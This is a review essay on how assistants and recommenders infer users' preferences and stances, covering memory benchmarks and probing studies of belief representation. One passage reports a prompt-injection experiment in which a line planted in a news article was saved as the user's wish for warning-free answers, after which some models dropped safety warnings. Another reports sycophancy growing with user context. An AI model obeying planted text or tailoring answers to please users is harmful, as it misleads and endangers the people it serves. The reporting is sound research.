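Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that a site shows, learn largely from engagement, such as clicks, shares and purchases. But people also click on things out of anger or suspicion, or as part of their job. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with users' stated preferences by asking Twitter users about posts chosen by the site's engagement-based algorithm and posts in reverse-chronological order (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2025). The algorithm favoured emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. People's stated preferences are an imperfect standard too, since some will ask for serious news but enjoy gossip more.

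Some newer systems have a language model interpret the records. *MemRerank* (2026) gives a model each purchase's category, product description and sometimes a review, and has it extract up to three "preference facts" that the input directly supports. The input has no field for who the product was for, so a gift looks like any other purchase unless the buyer mentions it in a review. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) has a model describe the "psychological drivers" behind a purchase history in the customer's voice. Its prompt recommends cautious phrases such as "I seem to be". Given three books on roulette, a model might write "I seem to be drawn to risk" and still be wrong about the copywriter.

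Test data can build in the same assumption. The instructions for simulated conversations in *Know It, Act on It* (2026) require each request to reveal a preference that the user never states. In one example, a user says her mother has been urging her to eat less sugar since a doctor put the mother on metformin, a diabetes drug. A perceptive reader should infer a family history of diabetes, which is a reasonable inference. But if every request in a test reveals something about the user, the test never penalizes a model for always drawing such conclusions.

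### What an assistant writes down

Many assistants now keep notes about users between conversations. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) found that some systems store only what the user said, while others also store what the system inferred about the user. GAIA, one of the systems it examined, excludes the assistant's own claims from the evidence so that its guesses aren't treated as facts about the user.

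*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant can mistake a work request for a personal preference. A user asks for a vegetarian restaurant for a farewell dinner because a colleague doesn't eat meat, and the assistant notes that the user is a strict vegetarian. Three weeks later, she asks for a steakhouse for her own birthday, and the assistant warns her about her diet.

Their remedy is to test a note before storing it. A model invents three future requests: one where the note should help, one where it shouldn't matter, and one where the person, time or situation has changed. The model answers each request with and without the note, then judges in separate steps whether the note improved the answers. The researchers tried this on 1,079 notes that real users had marked as worth keeping or not, using invented conversations as background.

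The method was right 75 per cent of the time, but storing every note would have been right 72 per cent of the time, because users wanted to keep most of them. The method rejected only 5 of the 15 notes that confused the user with someone else, and 4 of the 31 that applied a fact in the wrong context. These samples are small, but these two kinds of mistake matter most for the copywriter.

An assistant can also record a single remark as a lasting trait. In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), a simulated user asked about something like a dinner menu or a parking form and mentioned that she got anxious and was hopeless with numbers and forms. Three of five models recorded this in their notes every time, and the other two did so 99 and 78 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Luna wrote that the user "gets anxious easily" and instructed the assistant to use gentle language. Four of the models later left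 out important information more often when answering on unrelated subjects, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Some of this increase came simply from having an earlier chat. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase, of 8 points.

Cahyono's other experiment is a purer case of mistaking someone else's words for the user's. The user asked for a two-line summary of a news article in which someone had planted a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the planted line every time as the user's wish for short answers without warnings. In later conversations, 93 per cent of Gemini's answers and 84 per cent of DeepSeek's left out something important. When asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini answered "Under an eave or awning" and dropped its warning about attached garages. Claude Haiku 5.5 never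 saved the planted wish, so the mistake is avoidable. The experiment doesn't show whether Haiku attributed the line to someone other than the user or rejected it because it was addressed to assistants.

### When to ignore a correct note

A user's stored preference can be accurate but irrelevant to a request. For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm doesn't want it when she asks for something to help her sleep. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark for this problem. A model reads a request and a stored preference, then decides whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. GPT-4.1 helped generate the data by starting from everyday requests and inventing preferences to fit each of these three labels. People then checked more than 1,000 items,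 and 953 of them became the test set. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 | 51 |

The models were bad at judging whether a preference applied, even though the prompt told them to consider it. When there were several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly for 73 per cent of requests, while no model did so for more than 6 per cent. Feng and colleagues also claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but results from four models are weak evidence for a trend. GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest.

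Their proposed fix works like the listener in the Rational Speech Act model, who asks what a speaker would have said if she had meant something else. For a request *q*, a stored preference *m* and a possible intent *i*,

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\; P(i \mid m)$$

Suppose a user loves strong rhythms, so there is an 80 per cent chance that she wants lively music on any given occasion. Suppose also that she asks for "something to help me sleep" on 1 per cent of the occasions when she wants lively music and 30 per cent of the occasions when she wants calm music. Her request then raises the probability that she wants calm music from 20 to 88 per cent. According to Feng and colleagues, a method built on this idea improved models' accuracy by about 35 per cent and fixed nearly 80 per cent of the bad cases they collected from a commercial assistant.

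Newer models can do better in some settings. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether models drop a user's favourite style where it doesn't belong, such as when a user who likes sarcasm needs a letter for the American immigration service. GPT-5.2 was the most selective of the models it compared, while Gemini 3 Pro did poorly. An official letter is an easy case, though, because the genre alone rules out sarcasm.

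### Different wishes at work and at home

The copywriter may want her assistant to send work emails without asking, but to check with her before it writes to her mother. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can learn such differences. Its benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users with personalities taken from characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. The researchers changed the names and places so that a model couldn't rely on having read about the shows.

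Each user has 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as how much it explains and when it acts alone. Each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life. The assistant has to learn these settings from the user's reactions over 99 sessions covering four months. Five of each user's settings change during that time.

The two settings differ in only 18 of the 56 pairs of user and preference. An assistant that knew one correct setting for each preference and used it everywhere would get 84 per cent of the cases right (leaving aside the later changes) without distinguishing work from home. Li and colleagues also score the 18 pairs separately. They tested four memory systems with four language models. Assistants using systems that search past conversations for relevant passages did no better than assistants with no memory. Keeping notes in files improved accuracy,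 but the assistants then applied preferences in the wrong context.

These preferences are about how the user wants to be helped, and the user really has both the work preference and the personal one. The copywriter's casino slogans are a different problem, because they may not express any preference of hers.

### Recording the person, the task and the evidence

Some designers try to prevent mistakes by limiting what enters memory. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that adds something to a user's profile only if she explicitly states a lasting fact about herself or asks it to remember one. If she says "only sixty tonight", the limit applies only to tonight's shopping. This rule would stop the assistant from inferring that a copywriter loves casinos because she writes slogans for one, but it would also miss everything she likes and never mentions. *VISAGENT* (2026) keeps stated preferences,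 recurring choices and temporary tasks in separate stores. This handles a single odd purchase well, but a copywriter who works for a casino all year also makes recurring choices for her job, which could be stored as her own preferences.

A more detailed proposal comes from Tonni (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*. Each memory records a person, a task and a type of evidence, which is either a one-off choice or an explicit preference. The user then decides

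- whether the assistant may mention the fact when she asks about it;
- whether it may use the fact for recommendations on the same task, on any task, or not at all;
- whether the fact may count as a lasting preference, which requires an explicit statement and applies only to the original task.

The assistant can never use the memory for somebody else or infer a personality trait from it. So it could remember that the copywriter bought three books on roulette for the campaign and suggest a fourth for the same campaign, but it could not conclude that she likes roulette or enjoys taking risks.

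This depends on knowing where a task ends. For example, if someone buys a desk for a temporary workspace, a bookcase for her new flat may or may not be part of the same task. Tonni tested software on 24 invented pairs of requests. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 11 of the 12 pairs that belonged to one task and never treated two different tasks as one. The labels were drafted with AI help, so they may favour a model's idea of a task. The prototype instead asks the user to confirm the task, and it wrongly blocked all 12 requests in which the task had a new name.

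People also misjudge their own rules. In a pilot, 20 friends and classmates of the researchers each chose a rule for the desk and saw one use it allowed and one it blocked. When asked to predict whether the rule would allow two further uses, ten of them were wrong or unsure about at least one. The prototype's replies are fixed templates, so the work doesn't show whether a language model would obey such rules.

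### From conversations to politics

Models also infer users' politics from what they talk about. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. Two models then inferred each student's politics from the conversations. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini somewhat accurate for 71 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 per cent. Always guessing "liberal" would have been roughly right for 45 per cent too, since 17 of the 38 called themselves liberal or very liberal. Where a model had inferred a student's views accurately, its explanations of political topics also moved closer to those views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

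The researchers also measured agreement by giving models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and checking whether the answers found any fault with the writer. Adding a summary of a student's conversations increased agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. Invented conversations unrelated to the student also increased agreement, by 9 per cent for Gemini and 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. So part of the increase may come from having any long conversation in the context, whatever it reveals about the user.

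*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) used similar posts and got a milder result. Knowing about the user made seven of nine models more emotionally supportive, but didn't significantly change how any of them assigned blame. Judges for a benchmark excerpted in *Memadapter* (2026) make a similar distinction, accepting an answer that adapts its tone to the user but not one that distorts facts or moral claims to fit the user's remembered bias.

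In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT much more explicit political evidence. They told it four opinions, on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers used "economy" and "local" more often for the persona with Republican views, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the one with Democratic views. They used a single account for each persona's memory, so chance may explain some of the differences. Because the personas stated their opinions outright, it was reasonable to infer their politics, even if it was not reasonable to tailor the answers. Neither this experiment nor the one with students included a user who argued for gun rights because a client or a debating coach had asked her to.

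### Asking for a one-sided essay

A student who asks for an essay in favour of banning casinos may have been assigned that side in a debate. She would then be preparing words whose principal (Goffman's term for the person whose position they express) is somebody else, or nobody. Her request is still weak evidence of her views, because people who ask for such an essay probably oppose casinos more often than the average person does. But it is much weaker evidence than if she had written, "I think we should ban casinos. Do you agree?"

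Researchers can distinguish the two by labelling a request's task separately from its stance. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) labels each political request by its topic, its task (help with writing, information or opinion) and the stance its wording conveys. The student's essay and the campaigner's question would have the same topic and stance but different tasks.

On real requests from chat logs, human annotators scored 0.97 out of 1 at identifying writing tasks, compared with 0.40 for information tasks and 0.27 for opinion tasks. An assistant could presumably spot most writing requests too, and avoid treating their contents as the user's beliefs. The stance label alone isn't enough for this, because it describes the request rather than the user. A campaigner who wants a speech for herself and a speechwriter who wants one for a client can type the same words.

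### Gifts, clients and the missing test

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a stated purpose of this kind. In its system, one model writes notes about the user and another answers her requests. Each note includes the evidence for it, the situations where it applies and whether it still holds. The paper tests the system on ten minimal pairs. In one pair, the user says either that she bought jasmine tea again and loved it, or that she bought it as a birthday gift for her sister, who loves it. She later asks what to buy for herself. The correct answer is jasmine tea in the first version and something completely new in the second.

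Both answering models got all ten of the first kind right. Qwen3.5-397B got none of the gift conversations right, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got one. These low scores are weak evidence that the models can't distinguish a gift from a personal taste, because every conversation also began with the user saying that she had recently got into the product herself. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensible to recommend jasmine tea to someone who has just said she likes it. In all ten gift conversations, the notes correctly recorded that the product was a birthday gift for the user's sister.

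Another of their tests shows more clearly that a good note isn't enough. When users had asked the assistant to forget a preference, the notes recorded the request every time, but one model followed it in only one case out of ten and the other in only two. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found something similar in three other memory systems, where 61 to 62 per cent of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

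None of these studies tests a statement like "this was for a client". In a direct test, a user could ask for a weekend at a casino hotel and add "It's for me", "It's for my mother" or "It's for a client", without saying anything else about casinos. She would then ask for one of three trips in a new conversation. The table shows when the assistant should use what it learned in the first conversation.

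| The first trip was for | "Plan a trip for me" | "Plan a trip for my mother" | "Plan another trip for that client" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Use | Ignore | Ignore |
| Her mother | Ignore | Use | Ignore |
| The client | Ignore | Ignore | Use |

An assistant that forgot everything would be right in six of the nine cells, so the test should give credit only when the assistant gets a whole row right. The test should also check the stored note separately from the later answer, to show where a mistake began. If the user has booked a casino for a client and someone asks whether she likes casinos, the assistant should be able to answer "can't tell".

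Some versions should mention work even though the request is personal, as in "I'm at work, so be quick, but find me a casino hotel for my weekend off." Others should repeat the client's booking ten times, which ought to leave the estimate of the user's own taste almost unchanged. Others should have the user add afterwards that she envied the client, which ought to raise the estimate.

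## Are intentions and beliefs represented inside the model, or guessed from surface cues?

A language model may give a wrong answer about the copywriter's stance even though its activations contain the correct information, or reach the right answer by relying only on the phrase "for work". Researchers can use the activations to help tell these cases apart, but they first need a standard for what counts as a representation of the stance.

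### What would count as a representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), set out three conditions that a pattern of activations must meet to represent some property of a text. For the copywriter's stance, they come to roughly this:

- information: the pattern differs depending on whether she approves of gambling;
- use: the model relies on the pattern in some task, such as predicting whether she would enjoy a weekend in Las Vegas;
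- misrepresentation: the pattern can be wrong, and the model's answers then go wrong in a matching way.

Misrepresentation is the least obvious of these. If the pattern wrongly marks the copywriter as a keen gambler, the model should recommend the casino hotel and predict that she knows the rules of blackjack and would like a set of poker chips. If changing the pattern produces gibberish instead, the pattern affects the model's output, but there is little reason to think that it represents her stance.

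Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They were writing about a model's own beliefs, so accuracy meant matching the facts, whereas for the copywriter it means matching her stance. Coherence requires that activations which mark "she approves of gambling" as true also mark "she doesn't approve of gambling" as false. Uniformity requires the same pattern to work across subjects, so a pattern for endorsement should apply to lawyers and actors as well as copywriters. A model can meet these standards to different degrees. (Whether meeting them gives activations any real content is a philosophical dispute.)

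### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to check for this. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

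$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe scores 90 per cent on the real task and 85 per cent on random labels, its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) is only 5 points, so the 90 per cent score shows little about the model.

A probe can pass a shuffled-label check and still depend on ordinary features of the text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Given pairs of short chat messages, one by a person and one by an AI, the typical probe ranked the AI message as more AI-like in about 83 per cent of pairs. With shuffled labels, this fell to 50 per cent, so the probes had not just memorised the texts. But a simple classifier that used only word frequencies, without a language model, scored about 89 per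 cent.

The probes also failed to carry over to other texts. When Laubrock trained them on newspaper articles and applied them to the chat messages, the typical probe for Google's Gemma models ranked only about 37 per cent of pairs correctly, worse than guessing. The features that marked AI writing in the articles evidently marked human writing in the chats. A probe for endorsement could fail in the same way if it had learned to treat "for work" as a sign that the speaker doesn't endorse a statement, and was then applied to someone who says she'd have done the work for free.

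Steering can provide evidence that the model uses the information a probe detects, which the probe alone does not show. As a control, researchers also push the activations the same distance in a random direction, which should not have the same effect.

### A character's belief and the facts

Stories about people who miss an event are useful here because the character's belief differs from the truth. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct many stories like this, each followed by a statement.

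| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor doesn't see the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." | True, and Noor believes it | True, but Noor doesn't believe it |
| "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." | False, and Noor doesn't believe it | False, but Noor believes it |

The researchers trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. The best probe for whether the statement was true was 97.8 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most probes for what the character believed did no better than guessing, but some in the middle layers did, and the best was 78.3 per cent accurate.

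A linear probe could not reach 78 per cent if the activations encoded only two separate facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. Noor believes the statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. A linear probe adds up evidence, and no sum of the two facts can pick out both of these cases and exclude the other two. The probe could therefore get at most three of the four cases right, or 75 per cent. It would always be right when Noor saw the swap and right half the time when she didn't, or the reverse. The best probe was right 81 per cent of the time when the character saw the event and 76 per cent when she didn't, so the activations seem to already combine the two facts to some extent.

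Another kind of probe sorted the statements into all four cells. The best one was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This result is weaker evidence about Noor's belief because a probe can sort the cells using the two simple facts without combining them.

Zhu and colleagues used the directions from these four-way probes to steer Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat. They pushed the activations towards the case in which the statement is false but the character believes it, and asked the models what the character believed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column counts a story as correct only if the model got both versions right.

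| Model | Steering | Character saw the event | Character didn't see it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral | Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral | Towards false but believed | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek | Random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek | Towards false but believed | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral got fully right but did not increase DeepSeek's share. DeepSeek more often answered that characters were mistaken, which was correct in one version and wrong in the other.

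Steering directly towards "the character believes this statement" barely changed Mistral's answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal for the facts may have overpowered the signal for the belief. But the direction that worked may have represented something simpler, such as "the character missed the event". That would explain why both models did worse when the character had seen everything. Some of Mistral's decline, however, came from answers that the grading program couldn't interpret.

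The same direction also raised Mistral's false-belief score from 64 to 71 per cent on ToMi, a set of stories in which people leave a room and someone moves an object. Those stories don't say that anyone "does not see" a swap, so the direction wasn't tied entirely to that phrase. But Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found that models' representations of characters' beliefs were sensitive to changes in the prompt, including changes that should have helped.

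### How a model finds the right belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps between reading a story and answering a question about it. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Its instructions are to answer "unknown" if that person did not fill the container and could not see it being filled.

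The mechanism resembles a cloakroom, where the attendant attaches one copy of a number to a coat, gives the guest another, and later matches the two. It has four main steps:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the markers for Bob and the bottle, along with beer's own marker.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it matches their markers with the stored copies and retrieves the marker "first drink".
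4. It uses this marker to retrieve the word "beer".

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a source story into a target story. In one test, the right answer to the source story was "tea", the first drink it mentioned, and the right answer to the target story was "coffee", the second drink it mentioned. When they copied the activations at the last word of the prompt after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activations contained the drink itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". Beer was the first drink in the target story, so the activations must have carried something like "the first drink". The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

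This is strong evidence of use, and the error is predictable, as Harding's misrepresentation condition requires. If the model relied only on familiar phrases, there would be no particular reason to expect "beer". However, the researchers used only stories the model had answered correctly, so the experiment doesn't explain the mistakes models make on their own.

It's also unclear how much of this mechanism concerns belief. If nobody can see anybody else, "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?", so a record of who did what would be enough to answer both. No character in these stories has a false belief either, since each container is filled only once.

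The versions in which characters can watch each other are more informative. If Bob can observe Carla, he has a belief about the cup even though he never touched it. The researchers took a story in which he couldn't see her and replaced the activations of the sentence about who could see whom with those from a story in which he could. Between layers 10 and 23, this changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing the activations at the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. From layer 24 to 31, the answer changed only when both sets of activations were replaced. We would expect this if the model matches two copies of a marker, as it does for the drinks. The researchers couldn't establish exactly what this match retrieves.

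The mechanism has limits. When the researchers added a third character, container and drink, all three models they tested could handle stories without observation, but none consistently solved stories with it. They also ran preliminary tests on BigToM, the collection that contains Noor's story. The steps looked similar and occurred at similar layers, but the information lay along different directions in the activations. This counts against a uniform representation across kinds of story, and it means that a probe trained on one kind might fail on another even though the model solves both in the same way.

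### Do models reuse belief tracking to interpret remarks?

To understand what a speaker means, a listener often has to consider what she believes and wants, so models might use the same mechanisms to interpret language and to reason about mental states. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on 22 sets of questions about mental states and 16 about pragmatics, such as what a speaker implied. The two scores had a correlation of 0.68, so either one accounts for about 46 per cent of the variation in the other.

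Better models tend to do better at everything, so some correlation between mental-state and pragmatics scores was likely even if the two skills have nothing in common. After allowing for model size and type of training, mental-state scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did. That makes general language ability a less likely explanation for the correlation, but other shared abilities, such as reasoning, could still explain it.

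The researchers then looked for shared units, the individual numbers that make up a model's activations, in 20 of the models. They borrowed a method from brain imaging that compares activity during stories that require reasoning about minds and stories that don't. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The model must predict where Tom will look first. In a control story, a transit agency changes a bus time after printing the schedule, and the model must identify what the printed schedule shows. Both stories involve outdated information, but only Tom's requires reasoning about a person's belief.

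Other stories involved economic games, moral responsibility or communicative intent (whether a remark was literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless). For each kind of story, the researchers selected up to 1 per cent of a model's units, those whose activations differed most between these stories and the controls. They set these units to zero and tested the model again. For comparison, they also disabled the same number of units whose activations differed least.

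The table shows the average loss in log-odds, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. A loss of 0.25 would lower a score of 60 per cent to about 54 per cent, and a loss of 0.06 would lower it to about 58.5 per cent.

| | Mental-state questions | Pragmatics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from disabling the selected units | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) |
| Extra loss compared with the other units | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

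Disabling the comparison units did roughly three quarters as much damage as disabling the selected units, so most of the damage was not specific to the selected units. The extra loss from disabling the selected units was small but similar for both kinds of question, which is modest evidence that the model uses some of the same machinery for both. It is uncertain whether disabling the selected units hurt pragmatics more than general language ability, because the interval for that difference (−0.07 to 0.41) includes zero.

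The results for communicative intent matter most for stance. Disabling the communicative-intent units did not clearly hurt performance on either kind of question more than disabling the comparison units did, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling. Many of the intent units were in the last layers, so they may have been involved more in choosing between labels such as "ironic" and "deceitful" than in interpreting the speaker. The researchers also selected the units using only one prompt format, and a different wording might have identified different units.

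Disabling the units selected using the belief stories and the economic games did about as much damage to entity tracking, the ability to keep track of objects as they change or move. This fits the lookback mechanism. Part of what models use for both belief and pragmatics may be a general method for recording which person goes with which object or statement.

### When a model's answers don't reflect what it represents

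Laubrock's work on AI authorship also shows that a model can contain information that its answers don't reflect. He compared six base models, which have had only their initial training, with versions that had also been post-trained to act as assistants. Probes on summaries of textbook chapters typically ranked more than 99 per cent of pairs correctly. But when Laubrock asked the models directly who had written a text, many did little better than guessing, and some did much worse. For newspaper articles, the post-trained Qwen3-8B rated the AI text as more AI-like in only about 24 per cent of pairs.

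A general tendency to answer "human" couldn't cause this, because it would affect every text alike. The answers to the chat messages point to a different cause. Most of the post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, although these were poor clues in that collection. So a model can contain the relevant information and still guess from surface cues.

On average, post-training made the answers worse. The mean loss would reduce the share of pairs ranked correctly from 50 per cent to about 41 per cent. The average loss was only slightly smaller when Laubrock used three different wordings, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text collection got worse with every wording.

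He then copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, to see where the change happened. Halfway through the network, copying the activations for the question and answer that followed the text transferred the full difference between the versions on the textbook summaries, while copying those for the text itself had no effect. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed mainly how the models used the text to answer the question, although the activations for the text also contributed in the lower layers of Apertus.

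Post-training can also help models use the information they represent when they answer. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training fixed their answers.

These findings do not concern stance, but they affect how to interpret the tests that do. For example, a model that fails to confirm that a user holds a false belief they have stated may still represent that belief correctly. Improvements are also ambiguous. In Prakash and colleagues' work, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B answered 43 per cent of the stories with observation correctly, and the version trained to follow instructions answered 91 per cent. The extra training may have improved how the model represented the characters' beliefs, or only how it used those representations.

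### Why a belief about keys is not a disclaimer

When a story says that Bob put beer in a bottle, the model can answer a question about what he believes is in the bottle by finding the word "beer" in the story. The copywriter's remark, "I wrote the casino's campaign for work. I don't gamble," contains no word for her stance, so the model has to infer it from what she did, what she said and why she might have said it.

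The rules differ too. Someone who didn't see the coworker swap the milk still thinks the pitcher contains oat milk, whereas a disclaimer can be strong evidence, weak evidence or no evidence. The model also has to allow for the fact that the copywriter may be choosing her words to make an impression, while Tom's belief about his keys doesn't depend on what he wants other people to think of him.

Some of these mechanisms could still be useful. To interpret "My boss doesn't gamble", a model has to connect the habit with the boss rather than the copywriter, much as it connects the beer with Bob. But a model could make this connection without representing what either person thinks of casinos.

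### An experiment on the copywriter's stance

A good first test would use the coloured badges that show whether someone speaks for a client or for herself, because the story itself determines the right answer. Each story would have eight versions, combining two office rules, two badges and two remarks. Under one rule, a green badge means the wearer speaks for a client and a red badge means she speaks for herself. The other rule reverses the colours. The copywriter wears either green or red and says either "Casinos are wonderful" or "Casinos are dreadful". The right answer about her own stance is the view she expressed if she speaks for herself, and "can't tell" if she speaks for a client.

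Across the eight versions, neither badge colour consistently indicates sincerity. The model has to combine the badge colour with the rule, just as it has to combine the state of the pitcher with what Noor saw. A classifier that only adds up words and phrases can therefore identify whether she speaks for herself in at most 75 per cent of cases.

Researchers would train a probe on the activations at the end of her remark, before the model receives any question. The probe should exceed 75 per cent accuracy and do well for every combination of rule and badge. It should do no better than chance when the labels are random, and still work when the researchers reword the stories.

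They would then copy activations from one version into the other. In the original version, she says "Casinos are wonderful" for a client, so the answer to "Does she approve of casinos?" is "can't tell". In the second version, she says "Casinos are dreadful" for herself, so the answer is "no". If the activations copied from the second version into the original carry only the fact that she speaks for herself, the model should now answer "yes", because her words in the original are "Casinos are wonderful". Like "beer", "yes" would be wrong for both stories. If the activations carry the finished answer, the model should answer "no".

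The same change should make the model more likely to predict that she would accept a free weekend in Las Vegas. It shouldn't change the model's answers about the colour of her badge or what she said. As a control, copying activations from a story in which she also speaks for a client should change none of these answers.

The next step is to test ordinary disclaimers. The model reads that the copywriter's agency makes all its staff say either that they don't smoke or that they don't gamble, and then she says "I don't gamble." No rule in the story determines exactly how likely she is to approve of gambling, so the researchers would ask people and use their average answer as the standard. When her disclaimer is compulsory, they would steer the model toward treating her as speaking for herself, using the direction that separates this from speaking for a client in the badge stories. If the model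 treats a compulsory disclaimer like speaking for a client, it should then give her disclaimer more weight. If nothing changes, the researchers should look for a separate direction for disclaimers before concluding that none exists, since the directions for belief also differed between collections of stories.

The researchers should also examine the mistakes the model makes without intervention. Comparing the probe's reading with the model's answer would help explain each one.

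| Probe's reading of her role | Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The information is there, but the answer doesn't reflect it |
| Wrong | Wrong in the matching way | The model has misrepresented her role |
| Wrong | Right | The model used something that the probe missed |

Running the comparison on a base model and its post-trained version would show whether post-training changes the proportions of these cases.

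A last set of stories would use the secret roulette player to separate stance from commitment. The narrator reveals that the player loves roulette and plays every weekend. She then tells a colleague, while wearing the badge for her own opinions, that casinos are dreadful and that she never gambles. The model should answer that she likes casinos, but also that the colleague can hold her to what she said. The researchers would then copy in activations from a version in which she says the same words but really does hate casinos. This should change the answer about her stance, but not the answer about what the colleague can hold her to.

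## When a model speaks in a role, does it represent the claims as true?

A language model that plays Charles Darwin will deny any knowledge of DNA and may explain that light travels through an invisible ether, as physicists in Darwin's day believed. The claim about the ether is false, but it is what the character ought to say, so we can't tell from the answer whether the model's activations still mark the claim as false. This case differs from those of Noor and Bob, who were characters in stories that the model read, because here the model produces the character's words itself.

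### How a truth probe works

To look behind the words, researchers use truth probes. They give a model hundreds of short statements, half of them true, and record its activations at the end of each one. They then fit a formula that predicts which statements are true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight for each, and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction, and a statement scores higher the further its activations lie along it. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as the direction. Contrast-consistent search needs no labels and looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.

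Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a direction in a model's activations that separates true from false statements on one subject often does so on others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether wording alone could explain this. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97 per cent accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier given only the wording was 49 per cent accurate. But the probes didn't always work on new kinds of statement. When trained only on "larger than" statements, the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model got just 7 per cent of "smaller than" statements right, so it had nearly all of them backwards. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model got 55 per cent right.

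Probe results also depend on the layer. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes in early layers mainly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a proposal by Ying and colleagues that models have a range of truth directions, from general to field-specific, rather than a single one.

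### How earlier text changes the reading

Role-play puts a lot of text before a claim, so it matters how a probe responds to context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this with school science questions in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. In one example, the model reads a question about when New York has its shortest days, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and then a proposed answer. The premise supports "December" and contradicts "June".

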